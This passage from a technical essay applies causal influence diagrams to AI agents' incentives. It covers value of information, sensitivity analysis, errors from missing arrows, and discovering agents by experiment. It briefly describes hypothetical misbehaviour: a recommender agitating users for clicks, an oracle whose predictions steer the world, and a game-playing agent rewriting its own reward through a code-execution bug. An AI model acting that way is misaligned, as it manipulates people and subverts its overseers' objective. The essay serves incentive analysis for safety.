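Boeken and colleagues showed in 2026 that, under some smoothness conditions, the PC algorithm is consistent on an open and dense set of Bayesian networks. They also point to an assumption weaker than faithfulness, called u-minimality, that is enough for some algorithms to learn the graph. Both results concern pointwise consistency, so they guarantee the right graph eventually but do not give a sample size that works for every network. For a uniform guarantee, they return to requiring a minimum strength for every dependence. They conjecture that a version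 of strong faithfulness for more general distributions would be enough, but acknowledge that strong faithfulness, unlike ordinary faithfulness, fails on a set of parameters with positive volume.

An analyst who has to work with a learned diagram can also put back arrows whose deletion is uncertain. Wherever the algorithm returns "Unknown" or "apparently nonadjacent", the analyst draws an arrow in each direction that the order of events allows, then applies the incentive criteria to every resulting diagram. This will flag some incentives that do not exist, but it will not rule out an incentive just because a test missed a weak correlation.

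## When a small effect changes nothing and when it settles the decision

An optimal agent picks the best action available. If an effect is too small to change which action is best, it is worth nothing to the agent, but even a tiny effect decides what the agent does if it breaks a tie. The strength of an incentive is therefore not proportional to the size of the causal effect behind it.

### A forecast that is not worth having

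Suppose an agent predicts each morning whether a train will be on time, and earns a point if it is right. The train is on time with probability $p = 0.7$. The agent may be able to check an app whose forecast is correct with probability $q$, on punctual and late days alike. The diagram is:

- punctuality → forecast → prediction → point
- punctuality → point

Without the app, the best policy is to predict "on time" every day, which earns 0.7 points on average. With the app, the agent can ignore the forecast and still earn 0.7, or follow it and earn $q$. For any $q$ of at least 0.5, the value of information is therefore

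$$\max(q - 0.7,\; 0).$$

This is exactly zero for every $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7, even though the forecast and the train's punctuality are dependent whenever $q$ is above 0.5. When $q = 0.65$, for example, the train is on time 81% of the time after an "on time" forecast and 56% of the time after a "late" one, so the agent should predict "on time" either way. The correlation between forecast and punctuality is 0.28, and a statistician with about a hundred days of records would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

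The diagram admits value of information for the forecast, and response incentives on both the forecast and punctuality. This model has none of these, because its only optimal policy makes the same prediction every day. No effects cancel here, so the argument that exact cancellation has zero volume does not apply. If $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniform between 0.5 and 1, the forecast has no value whenever $q \le p$, which happens with probability one half.

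The result does not depend on the app being equally accurate on both kinds of day. Let $a$ be the chance of a "late" forecast on late days and $b$ the chance on punctual days, with $a > b$. The forecast has value only if the agent should follow it in both directions, which requires the probability $l$ that the train is late to satisfy

$$\frac{b}{a+b} < l < \frac{1-b}{2-a-b}.$$

The case $a < b$ is symmetric. If $l$, $a$ and $b$ are all uniform between 0 and 1, the average length of this interval is $2\ln 2 - 1$, or about 0.39, so the forecast is worthless in about 61% of models with this diagram.

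So the measure-zero defence fails for value of information and response incentives when the agent has few actions. It can still work for instrumental control incentives, because the sketch for those did not require knowing which decision was best.

As in the cipher-like proof for value of information, observations that are worthless alone can be valuable together. Suppose there are two apps, each correct 65% of the time, with independent errors. When both forecast "late", the train is late 60% of the time, so the agent should change its prediction. The pair is worth 4.1 points per hundred days, although either app alone is worth nothing. An auditor who tests one input at a time could therefore conclude that an agent has no use for any of them, even if it would use them together.

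### When the agent can adjust a little

Suppose the agent instead predicts the train's delay in minutes, $Y$, and loses the square of its error. Without further information, its best prediction is the average delay, and its expected loss is the variance of $Y$. If it can observe $X$, perhaps the rainfall, its best prediction is the average delay given that rainfall. The expected loss then falls by the variance of this conditional average:

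$$\text{value of information} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big).$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, this equals $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. It is zero only when the correlation is exactly zero, so the measure-zero defence holds here. But because the correlation is squared, a small one is almost worthless. With a correlation of 0.1, observing $X$ removes 1% of the expected squared error. If delays have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the typical error falls from 10 minutes to 9.95.

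The difference comes from the agent's options. An agent that predicts a number can adjust its prediction slightly when its belief changes slightly, but an agent that must answer "on time" or "late" has no option in between. If the agent must predict the delay in whole minutes, small changes in belief can again have no value. When the average delay is 5 minutes, an observation that never moves the expected delay by more than 0.4 minutes is worthless, because 5 remains the best answer. Everitt and colleagues define their models for variables with finitely many values, so strictly speaking all the decisions in them have this limitation, although the steps between options can be very small.

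*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives a general account of these cases. It defines the agent's confidence set as the beliefs at which every action that is optimal now would still be optimal. Information has value if and only if it has some chance of moving the agent's belief outside this set. For the agent that believes the train has a 70% chance of being on time, the set contains every such probability from 50% to 100%.

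They then distinguish three kinds of agent by how much a small amount of information is worth to each. The table applies this distinction to a forecast that is correct 51% of the time.

| Agent | Decision | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Predicts "on time" or "late" when 70% of trains are on time | 0 |
| Undecided | Predicts "on time" or "late" when 50% of trains are on time | 0.01 |
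| Flexible | States a probability, scored by squared error, when 50% of trains are on time | 0.0001 |

All three can occur in a single problem. De Lara and Gossner describe someone deciding how much insurance to buy, at a price made up of a fixed fee and a charge for each unit of cover. News will shift the estimated risk of a loss up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$. At low risk, the person buys no insurance whatever the news, so the news is worth nothing. At one level of risk, the person is indifferent between no insurance and a substantial policy. The news determines which is better, and its value is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Above that level, the person adjusts the cover slightly in response to the news. The old cover was already nearly right, so the value is proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$.

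### The value of slight information

Economists have studied this since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate their theorem. Let $\theta$ measure how much information the agent gets, with $\theta = 0$ for none, and let $V(\theta)$ be the highest attainable expected utility. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states of the world and finitely many signals, along with two further conditions:

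- The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly with $\theta$ at zero.
- Some optimal policy changes continuously as $\theta$ approaches zero, where it takes the same action $a_0$ after every signal.

If the policy is also smooth, a short calculation gives the result. Near the optimum, small changes in the policy have no first-order effect on utility, so only the changes in the signal probabilities matter:

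$$V'(0) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a_0, s) \sum_y \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} P_\theta(y \mid s) = 0.$$

Here $s$ is the state, $y$ the signal and $u$ the utility. The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of the signals always add up to 1.

Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, and show how it can fail. It can fail when two actions are tied, as they are for the undecided agent, because the best action then changes abruptly as soon as any information arrives. It can also fail when a signal is rarely informative but conclusive when it is. Suppose the station posts a notice on 2% of the days when the train is late, and never on other days. The notice has a correlation of only 0.12 with lateness, compared with 0.28 for the app that is right 65% of the time. But the agent gains a point whenever the notice appears, which is 0.6 points per hundred days, while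 the app is worth nothing. So a weak correlation doesn't show that an observation is worthless, even to a confident agent.

In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007), Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte found a condition that does not depend on the agent's preferences. In De Lara and Gossner's restatement, the marginal value of information is zero for every decision problem if the average movement in the agent's beliefs shrinks faster than $\theta$. Otherwise, slight information has positive marginal value in at least one decision problem.

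The answer also depends on how we measure information. In the example with normal variables, the value of information is $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Its slope at the point of no information is zero if we measure information by the correlation $\rho$, but positive if we measure it by $\rho^2$, the share of the variance explained. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average, for instance by the reduction in entropy. If the agent receives the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has positive marginal value. If it receives the least useful, and has finitely many actions worth considering, then for most starting beliefs a small enough amount is worthless. The station notice and the app illustrate the gap between these cases. Measured by the reduction in entropy,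 the app supplies about five times as much information as the notice.

Chade and Schlee point out that zero marginal value makes the demand for information jump as the price changes. Suppose each percentage point of the train app's accuracy above 50% costs $c$ points per hundred days. Perfect accuracy would raise the agent's earnings from 70 to 100 and cost $50c$. The agent does best by buying a perfect forecast if $c$ is 0.59 and none if $c$ is 0.61, and it wouldn't buy a small amount of accuracy at either price.

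### Two posts that are almost equally good

The same kind of jump affects what an agent does to the world. Suppose a recommender can show either a provocative post or a bland one, and each directly earns 0.3 clicks per user. Only the provocative post shifts users' opinions, and that shift brings in another 0.001 clicks per user. An exact optimiser shows everyone the provocative post. If the bland post directly earned 0.002 more clicks per user, the optimiser would never show the provocative one.

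Let $m$ be the provocative post's gain through opinions and $b$ the bland post's direct advantage. The attainable number of clicks per user is

$$0.3 + \max(m, b),$$

which changes continuously as $m$ and $b$ change. The share of users who see the provocative post is 100% if $m > b$ and 0% if $m < b$. The same holds in any model with finitely many actions and observations. Each fixed policy's expected utility varies continuously with the model's probabilities and utilities, and so does the maximum over policies, but the policy that attains the maximum can change abruptly.

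The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions in both cases. Even when it shows the bland post, giving users the opinions that the provocative post would have produced would add 0.001 clicks per user. The incentive is therefore the same size whether the recommender shifts everyone's opinions or nobody's. Even a larger effect may not lead the recommender to shift opinions. If the provocative post gains 0.1 through opinions but the bland post has a direct advantage of 0.2, the recommender never shows the provocative post.

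### What a threshold would have to measure

It is tempting to say that an incentive below some threshold can be ignored. The two posts show that the effect through opinions is the wrong quantity to compare with the threshold, at least for predicting behaviour. What matters is how much utility the agent would lose by giving up the behaviour that worries us:

$$\text{margin} = \mathcal{V}^*_{\text{with}} - \mathcal{V}^*_{\text{without}}.$$

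The first term is the best expected utility among policies that include the behaviour, and the second is the best among policies that avoid it. For the two posts, the margin is $m - b$. An exact optimiser chooses by the sign of the margin, so keeping the margin below a positive threshold, however low, does not guarantee that it will refrain. A threshold makes sense only for an agent that cannot detect, or does not act on, differences below a certain size.

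A threshold for the margin also has to be set relative to the scale of the utilities, because multiplying every utility by ten makes every margin ten times larger and changes no decision. The margin does not measure harm, since a recommender might shift the opinions of a million people for a gain of 0.001 clicks per person.

The effect that passes through opinions is hard to measure because, as Carey points out, data cannot always determine the nested counterfactual behind an instrumental control incentive, even in principle. He suggests either adding independence assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test. If we can run both policies, we can measure the margin without this problem, but we learn only which policy earns more, not whether the gain came through opinions.

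### Numerical sensitivity analysis

Decision analysts have long had methods for finding where a decision changes. These methods need numbers as well as the graph's arrows, and the numbers are usually uncertain. *Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2003) examines how sensitive the solution is to a single probability or utility, and how robust it is when several vary together.

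Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, give an efficient method for the first question. If we vary one probability $\tau$ and keep the others at their current values, adjusting only its complement, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line. The best attainable utility is the highest of these lines, so its graph is made of straight pieces with a kink wherever one strategy overtakes another. Let $E_s$ be the expected utility of strategy $s$ at the current value of $\tau$, and $k_s$ the slope of its line. Then $s$ overtakes the current best strategy, $s^*$, when $\tau$ has changed by

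$$\frac{E_{s^*} - E_s}{k_s - k_{s^*}}.$$

The nearest crossings on either side mark the ends of the *admissible interval*, within which the current strategy stays optimal.

In one example, a friend can pay for a weather report before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks the chance of sunshine is 0.6, and her best strategy is to buy the report and follow it. That strategy stays optimal for any chance of sunshine from 0.44 to 0.84. Outside that range, she does better to decide without buying the report.

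In the train example, the method shows how secure a finding of zero value is. Always predicting "on time" earns $p$, and following an app that is right 65% of the time earns 0.65. The app therefore has no value for any $p$ from 0.65 to 1, and our estimate of 0.7 is only 0.05 from the edge of that range. Varying one number at a time can overstate the safety margin, which is why Nielsen and Jensen's second question matters. With $p$ at 0.7, the app's accuracy would have to rise by more than 0.05 before it had value, but if $p$ falls by 0.03 while accuracy rises by 0.03, the agent should follow the app.

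Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams*, come closer to measuring the margin. They calculate what a decision-maker would lose by changing the policy at one decision while keeping the rest of the strategy. In their example, the owner of an oil field can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. Testing and then drilling only if the result is positive is worth as much to the owner as a guaranteed payment of \$5.21 million. Drilling without a test is worth \$3.17 million, so skipping the test would cost \$2.04 million. They express the results in dollars because the scale of utilities is arbitrary.

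In 1968, Howard distinguished two kinds of analysis. In one, the analyst changes a number and keeps the strategy fixed, and in the other, the analyst works out the best strategy again after each change. Only the second can reveal a sudden change in the best strategy. For example, an oil field's owner should drill without testing if indifferent to risk, test first if mildly averse to it, and do neither if strongly averse. An analyst who assumed drilling without testing throughout would see its value fall smoothly as risk aversion rose, but wouldn't see that the best decision had changed.

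### Noisy and partly trained agents

Real agents seldom choose exactly. One common model of a noisy agent gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility and $T$, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. With two actions, the agent chooses the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{margin}/T}}.$$

Noise in the recommender's choice, set by $T$, replaces the jump with a smooth curve. If the provocative post leads by 0.001 clicks and $T$ is 0.01, the recommender shows it to 52.5% of users. If it trails by 0.001, the share is 47.5%. Noise therefore weakens the incentive to show the provocative post, but the recommender still shows the worse post to some users. When $T$ falls to 0.0001, a lead of 0.001 is again enough for the provocative post to reach more than 99.99% of users.

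A partly trained agent is noisy for a different reason, because it has to learn which post is better. Suppose it shows each post equally often during a trial, counts the clicks, and then keeps the post with the higher observed click rate. The true click rates are 0.301 and 0.300.

| Times each post is shown | Chance of keeping the provocative post |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 69% |
| 1 million | 94% |
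| 10 million | over 99.99% |

This incentive would look harmless in a small trial. With enough data, the same learning rule settles on the provocative post almost every time, though the incentive has not changed.

Noise can also make an agent respond to information that has no value to an exact optimiser. In the earlier example, the app is right 65% of the time and 70% of trains are on time. With $T = 0.1$, the noisy agent predicts "on time" 99.8% of the time after an "on time" forecast but only 76% of the time after a "late" one, because the two predictions' chances of being right are much closer after a "late" forecast. There is no response incentive on the forecast, but it still changes the agent's predictions a lot. It also makes them slightly less accurate, since the agent is right 68.7% of the time with the app and 69.3% without it.

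## When the diagram is wrong

The soundness proofs apply to every model that has the diagram's arrows, so they don't cover a real system with an arrow that the analyst left out. Suppose the recommender's designers reward it for predicted clicks instead of real ones, but forget that its reward also includes a small bonus for the time users spend on the site. Suppose also that agitated users stay longer. The designers' diagram has no path from influenced opinions to the reward, so it rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The real system has such a path and may well have the incentive.

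Drawing an arrow that does not exist is usually a smaller mistake, except when the arrow points into the decision.

### Missing and surplus arrows

An extra arrow in an otherwise correct diagram can't make the analyst wrongly rule out an incentive if the arrow doesn't point into a decision. Suppose the diagram has every arrow that the real system has, plus an extra one from $A$ to $B$, where $B$ is not a decision. The function for $B$ is allowed to ignore $A$, so the real system is still one of the models with that diagram. If the diagram rules out an incentive, none of those models has it, including the real system.

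The same conclusion follows from each criterion separately:

- Instrumental control and impact incentives depend on directed paths from the decision. An extra arrow leaves all the existing paths in place.
- Value of information depends on an open path between $X$ and a utility downstream of the decision. An extra arrow does not change what the agent observes, so it blocks no chain or fork. A collider is open if we know it or one of its effects, and an extra arrow can only give it more effects. Every open path therefore stays open.
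- Response incentives and value of control depend on directed paths in the minimal reduction. Since open paths stay open, requisite links stay requisite, and the minimal reduction keeps all its arrows.

An extra arrow can put $X$ downstream of the decision. Value of information is then undefined for $X$, so the analyst gets no verdict rather than a false "no".

Now suppose the real system has the extra arrow and the analyst's diagram lacks it. The real diagram admits every incentive that the analyst's diagram admits, so the missing arrow can't cause a false alarm. But the real diagram may also admit incentives that the analyst has ruled out. Algorithms for learning diagrams from data tend to lose arrows, which makes this error a serious concern.

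Fault diagnosis has a similar asymmetry. In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how to find the components that caused a failure, given a causal graph of the system. They prove that adding arrows to the graph can only enlarge the set of explanations that fit the data, while a graph with too few arrows can exclude the true explanation. They also tested their method with wrong graphs on 100 simulated datasets. With the correct graph, it identified exactly the right components in 84% of cases in one run and 88% in another. The figure was 84% with 50% spurious arrows added and 76% with half of all the arrows deleted.

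Surplus arrows are safe, but each one may remove a guarantee. An analyst could avoid missing any arrows by drawing one from each variable to every later variable. But every variable between the decision and the utility would then lie on a path from one to the other, so the diagram could not rule out an instrumental control incentive on any of them.

### Arrows into the decision

The argument about surplus arrows relied on the fact that $B$ need not depend on $A$. It fails for information links because the agent chooses the function that determines its decision. An extra observation gives the agent a different problem with different optimal policies, and it affects which other observations are worth having.

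A wrong diagram can mislead in both directions. Suppose the designers of the grade predictor believe it is not given an applicant's high school, but many applicants mention their school in a personal statement that the predictor takes as input. The designers' diagram has no path from race to the predicted grade, so it rules out a response incentive on race. The correct diagram has a path through high school and admits the incentive. Any other missing arrow might give the same false reassurance.

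Suppose the designers believe that the predictor receives the high school as an input, but a software fault leaves that field blank. In their diagram, race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the high school is known. In reality the predictor does not receive the high school, so race helps it predict the grade. This time the surplus arrow, from high school to predictor, gives false reassurance. Designers who relied on the diagram might add an input correlated with race, expecting it not to improve the predictions.

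An extra link can hide a response incentive too. The calorie recommender normally ignores the walking-distance estimate because it also receives the step count. If the step count never arrives, the estimate is its only information about the wearer's activity. A diagram that still includes the link from the step count rules out a response incentive on the estimate, although the correct diagram admits one.

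This problem doesn't affect instrumental control and impact incentives when there is a single decision, because a directed path that starts at the decision can't return to it and so never uses an information link. With several decisions, an earlier decision can have influence through an information link into a later one, and that link counts as an ordinary arrow for the earlier decision.

| Error in a diagram with one decision | Value of information, response incentives, value of control | Instrumental control and impact incentives |
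|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow, not into the decision | False reassurance | False reassurance |
| Surplus arrow, not into the decision | False alarm | False alarm |
| Missing information link | Either | No effect |
| Surplus information link | Either | No effect |

### Two diagrams that fit the same data

Watching the agent may not reveal which diagram is right, however long we watch. Everitt and colleagues show this in an appendix to the 2021 paper with an agent that chooses $D = 0$ or $D = 1$. A variable $W$ always copies the decision. In the first diagram, both $D$ and $W$ have arrows to the utility, and in the second, only $D$ does:

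$$\text{first: } W = D,\; U = W + D \qquad\qquad \text{second: } W = D,\; U = 2D.$$

In both models, choosing 0 gives $W = 0$ and $U = 0$, and choosing 1 gives $W = 1$ and $U = 2$. The data are therefore identical under every policy, including policies that choose at random. But only the first model has an instrumental control incentive on $W$. The optimal choice is 1, and if $W$ alone took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, utility would fall from 2 to 1 in the first model and stay at 2 in the second.

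Neither more data nor randomising the decision would distinguish the two models, because $D$ determines $W$ in both. $W$ and $U$ therefore look independent given $D$, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would delete the arrow from $W$ to $U$. If the first diagram is correct, that deletion hides a real incentive. To tell the models apart, we have to change $W$ without changing $D$. If we keep the decision at 1 and force $W$ to 0, utility is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second.

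The recommender's engineers would face this problem if all its users were suggestible. In their logs, agitated users would click on political posts 50% of the time and calm users would click on apolitical posts 30% of the time. No one would see a political post while calm. The extra clicks might come from the agitation or from the posts themselves, and only the first explanation gives the recommender a reason to agitate people. To find out which is right, the engineers would need a way to calm users who have seen a political post and then count their clicks.

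A reversed arrow can be just as undetectable from the data. In the appendix's second example, two variables $Y$ and $W$ are always equal, and the agent sees $W$. If $Y$ causes $W$, changing $Y$ changes what the agent sees, so there can be a response incentive on $Y$, whereas if $W$ causes $Y$, changing $Y$ has no effect on what the agent sees. A diagram with this arrow reversed has one extra arrow and one missing arrow, so it can lead to both kinds of mistake at once.

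*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a general procedure for finding arrows by experiment. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, we fix every other variable, vary $W$, and see whether the distribution of $V$ changes. Fixing the other variables prevents effects along other paths from masking the arrow. The experimenter must be able to set every variable, which is realistic in a simulator but not for people's opinions. The variables must also be logically independent. If $W$ were defined as the share of political posts among those shown, nobody could change it without changing the posts, so asking for its separate effect would make no sense.

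### One system drawn two ways

Experiments on variables do not determine which variables to include or which part of the system to call the agent. Much depends on these choices, as Carey's thesis shows with Christiano's example of a Q-learner, a system that takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the future state when the utility node is the actual reward, but not when it is the estimate, even though neither version includes a false arrow.

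To see why the second diagram is misleading, suppose the system chooses between a provocative post, which leaves a user agitated, and a bland one, which leaves the user calm. Agitated users make 5 clicks the next day and calm users make 3. After enough training, the system's estimates for the two posts are 5 and 3, and it picks the provocative one. If agitated users made only 2 clicks, the estimates would be 2 and 3, and the system would pick the bland post. Its choice therefore depends on how many clicks agitated users make, but only because training put that information into the estimates.

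Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The method gives every variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which represents how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Researchers then intervene on mechanisms and observe which other mechanisms respond.

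Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips on ice to the other side 25% of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

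Two further checks identify the utility and the decision. First, the experimenters make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off, yet the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese's location, so getting the cheese is its utility. Second, they stop the mouse's choice from affecting anything else. If its policy then stops responding to changes in the ice and the cheese's location, the choice is a decision rather than a passive variable.

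Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents choose optimally after every intervention, that they never switch between equally good policies without a reason, and that experimenters can replace each variable's function with any other function of its parents. The proof therefore covers agents that already behave as the incentive theorems assume. The procedure might fail to detect a system that pursues a goal but adapts slowly or badly.

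Applying the procedure to the Q-learner shows that the second diagram is incomplete. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with an *actor*, which picks the action, and a *critic*, which estimates the reward. With the other mechanisms fixed, the actor doesn't respond to how actions affect the state, but the critic does, and the actor follows the critic. The correct diagram therefore has two agents. The single-decision criteria don't apply to it, and the paper leaves a suitable concept for joint incentives to future work. A coarser diagram that treats the two as one agent pursuing the actual reward is also accurate and admits instrumental control incentives on both the state and the reward.

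Carey objects that the answer still depends on what we count as a mechanism. If we let the table of estimates retrain, the system responds when agitation starts to reduce clicks, but if we treat the table as fixed, it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for a thermostat. An installed thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. They likewise classify most trained policies as non-agents once training stops, but the training process as part of an agent. For detecting goal-directed behaviour, they recommend including the process that created the system. That is sensible advice for the Q-learner, but where to draw the boundary is a judgement that experiments within a chosen boundary can't settle.

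The choice of variables also affects the labels. If the model omits a utility, the procedure labels that utility's parents as utilities instead. If an analyst left clicks out of the recommender's diagram, the procedure would label influenced opinions as a utility, as if they were an end in themselves rather than a means to clicks.

### One diagram with two readings

A single diagram can also describe two systems with different incentives. Kenton and colleagues make this point about the proposal to reward the recommender for predicted clicks. The diagram has no path from influenced opinions to the reward. But engineers commonly train click predictors on past user behaviour, which may already reflect the effect of the posts.

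With the invented figures for the hundred users, two systems with the same diagram show different posts. The first system's predictor learns from logs in which people clicked after the posts had changed their mood. It forecasts 38 clicks for political posts and 32 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows political posts and agitates the forty suggestible users. The second system's predictor forecasts how many clicks each post would get if everyone were in the mood that an apolitical post leaves them in. It forecasts 26 clicks for political posts and still 32 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows apolitical posts.

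The first system also adapts to how its posts influence people. If agitated suggestible users clicked on political posts only 30% of the time instead of 50%, the logs would contain 30 clicks for political posts, and the recommender would switch to apolitical ones after retraining. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system is influencing users in a goal-directed way, even though changing any one user's opinion does not change that user's predicted clicks.

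The soundness theorem is still true here. It shows that, with the reward function fixed, the recommender gains nothing by influencing users' opinions. But the reward function depends on how users react, and the diagram leaves this out. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical analysis of incentives is reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. A reward model that keeps learning from the people it affects breaks this condition.

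### Hidden common causes

The definitions require the noise terms to be independent, so a variable that affects two others needs a node of its own. A diagram that leaves out this node also leaves out the arrows from it to the other two variables.

Suppose the grade predictor's diagram omits parental income, which affects both which high school a student attends and the student's university grades. According to that diagram, race has no value of information once the predictor sees the high school. But race and parental income both affect which high school a student attends, so the high school is a collider. Among students at the same expensive school, race may be a clue to how rich their parents are, and so to their grades. The correct diagram therefore allows race to have value of information even when the predictor sees the high school.

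Leaving out a common cause that the decision can't affect doesn't change any verdict about instrumental control or impact incentives, because such a cause never lies on a directed path from the decision. The omission can still lead to wrong verdicts indirectly if the analyst learns the other arrows from data.

Hidden common causes can also distort experiments on mechanisms. Rahman and colleagues explain that if a hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$, changing the mechanism of $X$ can alter the observed relationship between $X$ and $Y$ even though the mechanism of $Y$ is unchanged. An experimenter might conclude that $Y$ had adapted, as an agent would. Kenton and colleagues' second check helps here, because a passive variable would still appear to respond after the experimenter cut off all its effects.

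### Agents that react to a policy

Other agents can create a path that is absent from a diagram of individual decisions. Suppose a diner decides on a tip after the waiter has served the meal. The service affects how much the diner enjoys the evening, but the tip comes too late to affect the service, so no path leads from the tip through the service to the diner's enjoyment. Yet if the diner is known to reward good service, the waiter may serve them better to earn the tip. If good service is worth 10 to the diner and the tip costs 3, the diner gains 7 from being known as someone who tips.

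A diner's tip has no effect on the service, but the diner's tipping policy does, because the waiter knows about it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a pair of agents with this structure, where each agent's choice affects the other's utility. Their assumptions exclude agents that exploit such influence, and they leave open which trained systems would learn to do so. A recommender could be in the diner's position if content creators study what it promotes and make more of the same.

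One solution is to make the policy the decision node and draw an arrow from it to the other agents' behaviour. The missing path then appears in the diagram as an ordinary path. But the analyst has to know which other agents are watching and has to distinguish policies from individual decisions. Kenton and colleagues trace some confusion in earlier work to a diagram that showed a policy as an ordinary variable.

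Treating others as agents can also remove false alarms. Carey notes that assuming a rival is rational limits how it could behave, which may let us rule out incentives that we would have to allow in a single-agent analysis.

### Causal structure that depends on events

A causal influence diagram has fixed arrows, but in some situations earlier events determine what affects what. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues includes such a case, although the paper presents it as a safety method. A question-answering system is rewarded for correct predictions. If the system is influential enough, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt could come true because investors panic when they hear it. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world with its answers.

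Armstrong's proposed solution, the *counterfactual oracle*, tosses a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns 1 if it was right and loses 1 if it was wrong. The system never gains by influencing the world, because on heads no arrow leads to the reward, and on tails no arrow leads from the answer to the world.

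A single diagram that covers both outcomes of the coin needs both arrows, because each is present some of the time. The diagram therefore has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive that the system can't have. Everitt and colleagues avoid this false positive by drawing a separate diagram for each outcome.

Including every arrow that might exist is cautious, but it can't always be done. Suppose two newspapers are working on the same story, and whichever publishes first influences the other. A diagram with arrows in both directions contains a cycle, which the framework does not allow, and a diagram with only one arrow lacks the one it needs when the other newspaper publishes first. Everitt and colleagues suggest decision trees and game trees for such cases. These can represent a different structure on each branch, but they are much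 larger, and both the 2019 paper and Carey's thesis leave incentive criteria for them to future work.

### A circuit that became a radio

An optimisation process can also find a physical path that nobody thought to include in the diagram. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment with evolvable hardware, in which an evolutionary algorithm designs real circuits. According to *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), the program worked with a simple arrangement of transistors, and the goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it evolved a circuit that produced the right output by acting as a radio receiver and picking up a signal from its surroundings. A long track on the circuit board served as the antenna, according to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio*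 (2002).

We can treat the choice of circuit as the decision and its score as the utility. The natural diagram is then:

- circuit design → output signal → score

The diagram has no node for radio waves in the laboratory, because nobody expected them to matter. But the waves affected the circuit's output, and the evolved design depended on them. The circuit would presumably stop working without them.

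The abstract reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines* gives three reasons why this could happen. The circuit evolved in a real environment, its parts had no fixed functions, and they were sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. Bird and Layzell also argue that simulations could hardly produce the same result. A simulated circuit can pick up radio waves only if a programmer included them, so whoever draws its diagram can, at least in principle, list everything that affects it.

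Inspecting the finished design may not reveal the extra arrow. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell often couldn't work out how a circuit produced its output, even when it followed the rules.

### How much designers know

A common reply to these worries is that designers know which arrows belong in the diagram because they built the system. Everitt and colleagues offer this as a partial answer in the 2021 paper, since many causal relationships follow directly from how designers specify an agent and its objective. Carey considers the criteria ideal for cases where experts know what affects what but not by how much. He adds that people with abundant experimental data may not need the criteria, because they can measure properties such as counterfactual fairness directly.

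The reply is strongest for the reward. The recommender's designers do not know everything that affects a user's opinions, but they can read the code that computes the reward and list its inputs. That may be enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive on opinions, which takes only one gap that every path from posts through opinions to the reward would have to cross. If the gap is in the reward code, mistakes in how the diagram represents users' psychology don't matter. A gap that rests on a claim about people, such as "these posts do not affect anyone's mood", is much less secure.

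If one of the code's inputs is a learned model, the designers need to read the code and also find out where the model's training data came from. The code that predicts clicks may use only the post and a stored model of the user, but that model may have been trained on logs of people whom earlier posts had agitated.

Designers also know which inputs they give a system, but not everything those inputs reveal. They can delete race from the grade predictor's inputs without knowing which remaining inputs are correlated with it. Because information links can mislead in both directions, an incomplete list of what the agent can infer is a problem for verdicts about value of information and response incentives, but not for those about instrumental control.

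Software can also contain paths of influence that its designers never intended. The 2019 paper mentions that the right sequence of moves in Super Mario World can make the game run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent playing the game could use this to rewrite its own reward. A diagram based on the game's rules would omit this path from the player's moves to the reward function.

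## Testing a diagram and bounding the effect of its errors

An analyst who suspects a diagram is missing an arrow can look for evidence that the arrow belongs there, or work out how much leaving it out could matter. Causal inference offers methods for both. Researchers designed most of them to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a drug or policy, so not all of them suit conclusions about incentives.

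### How small errors grow

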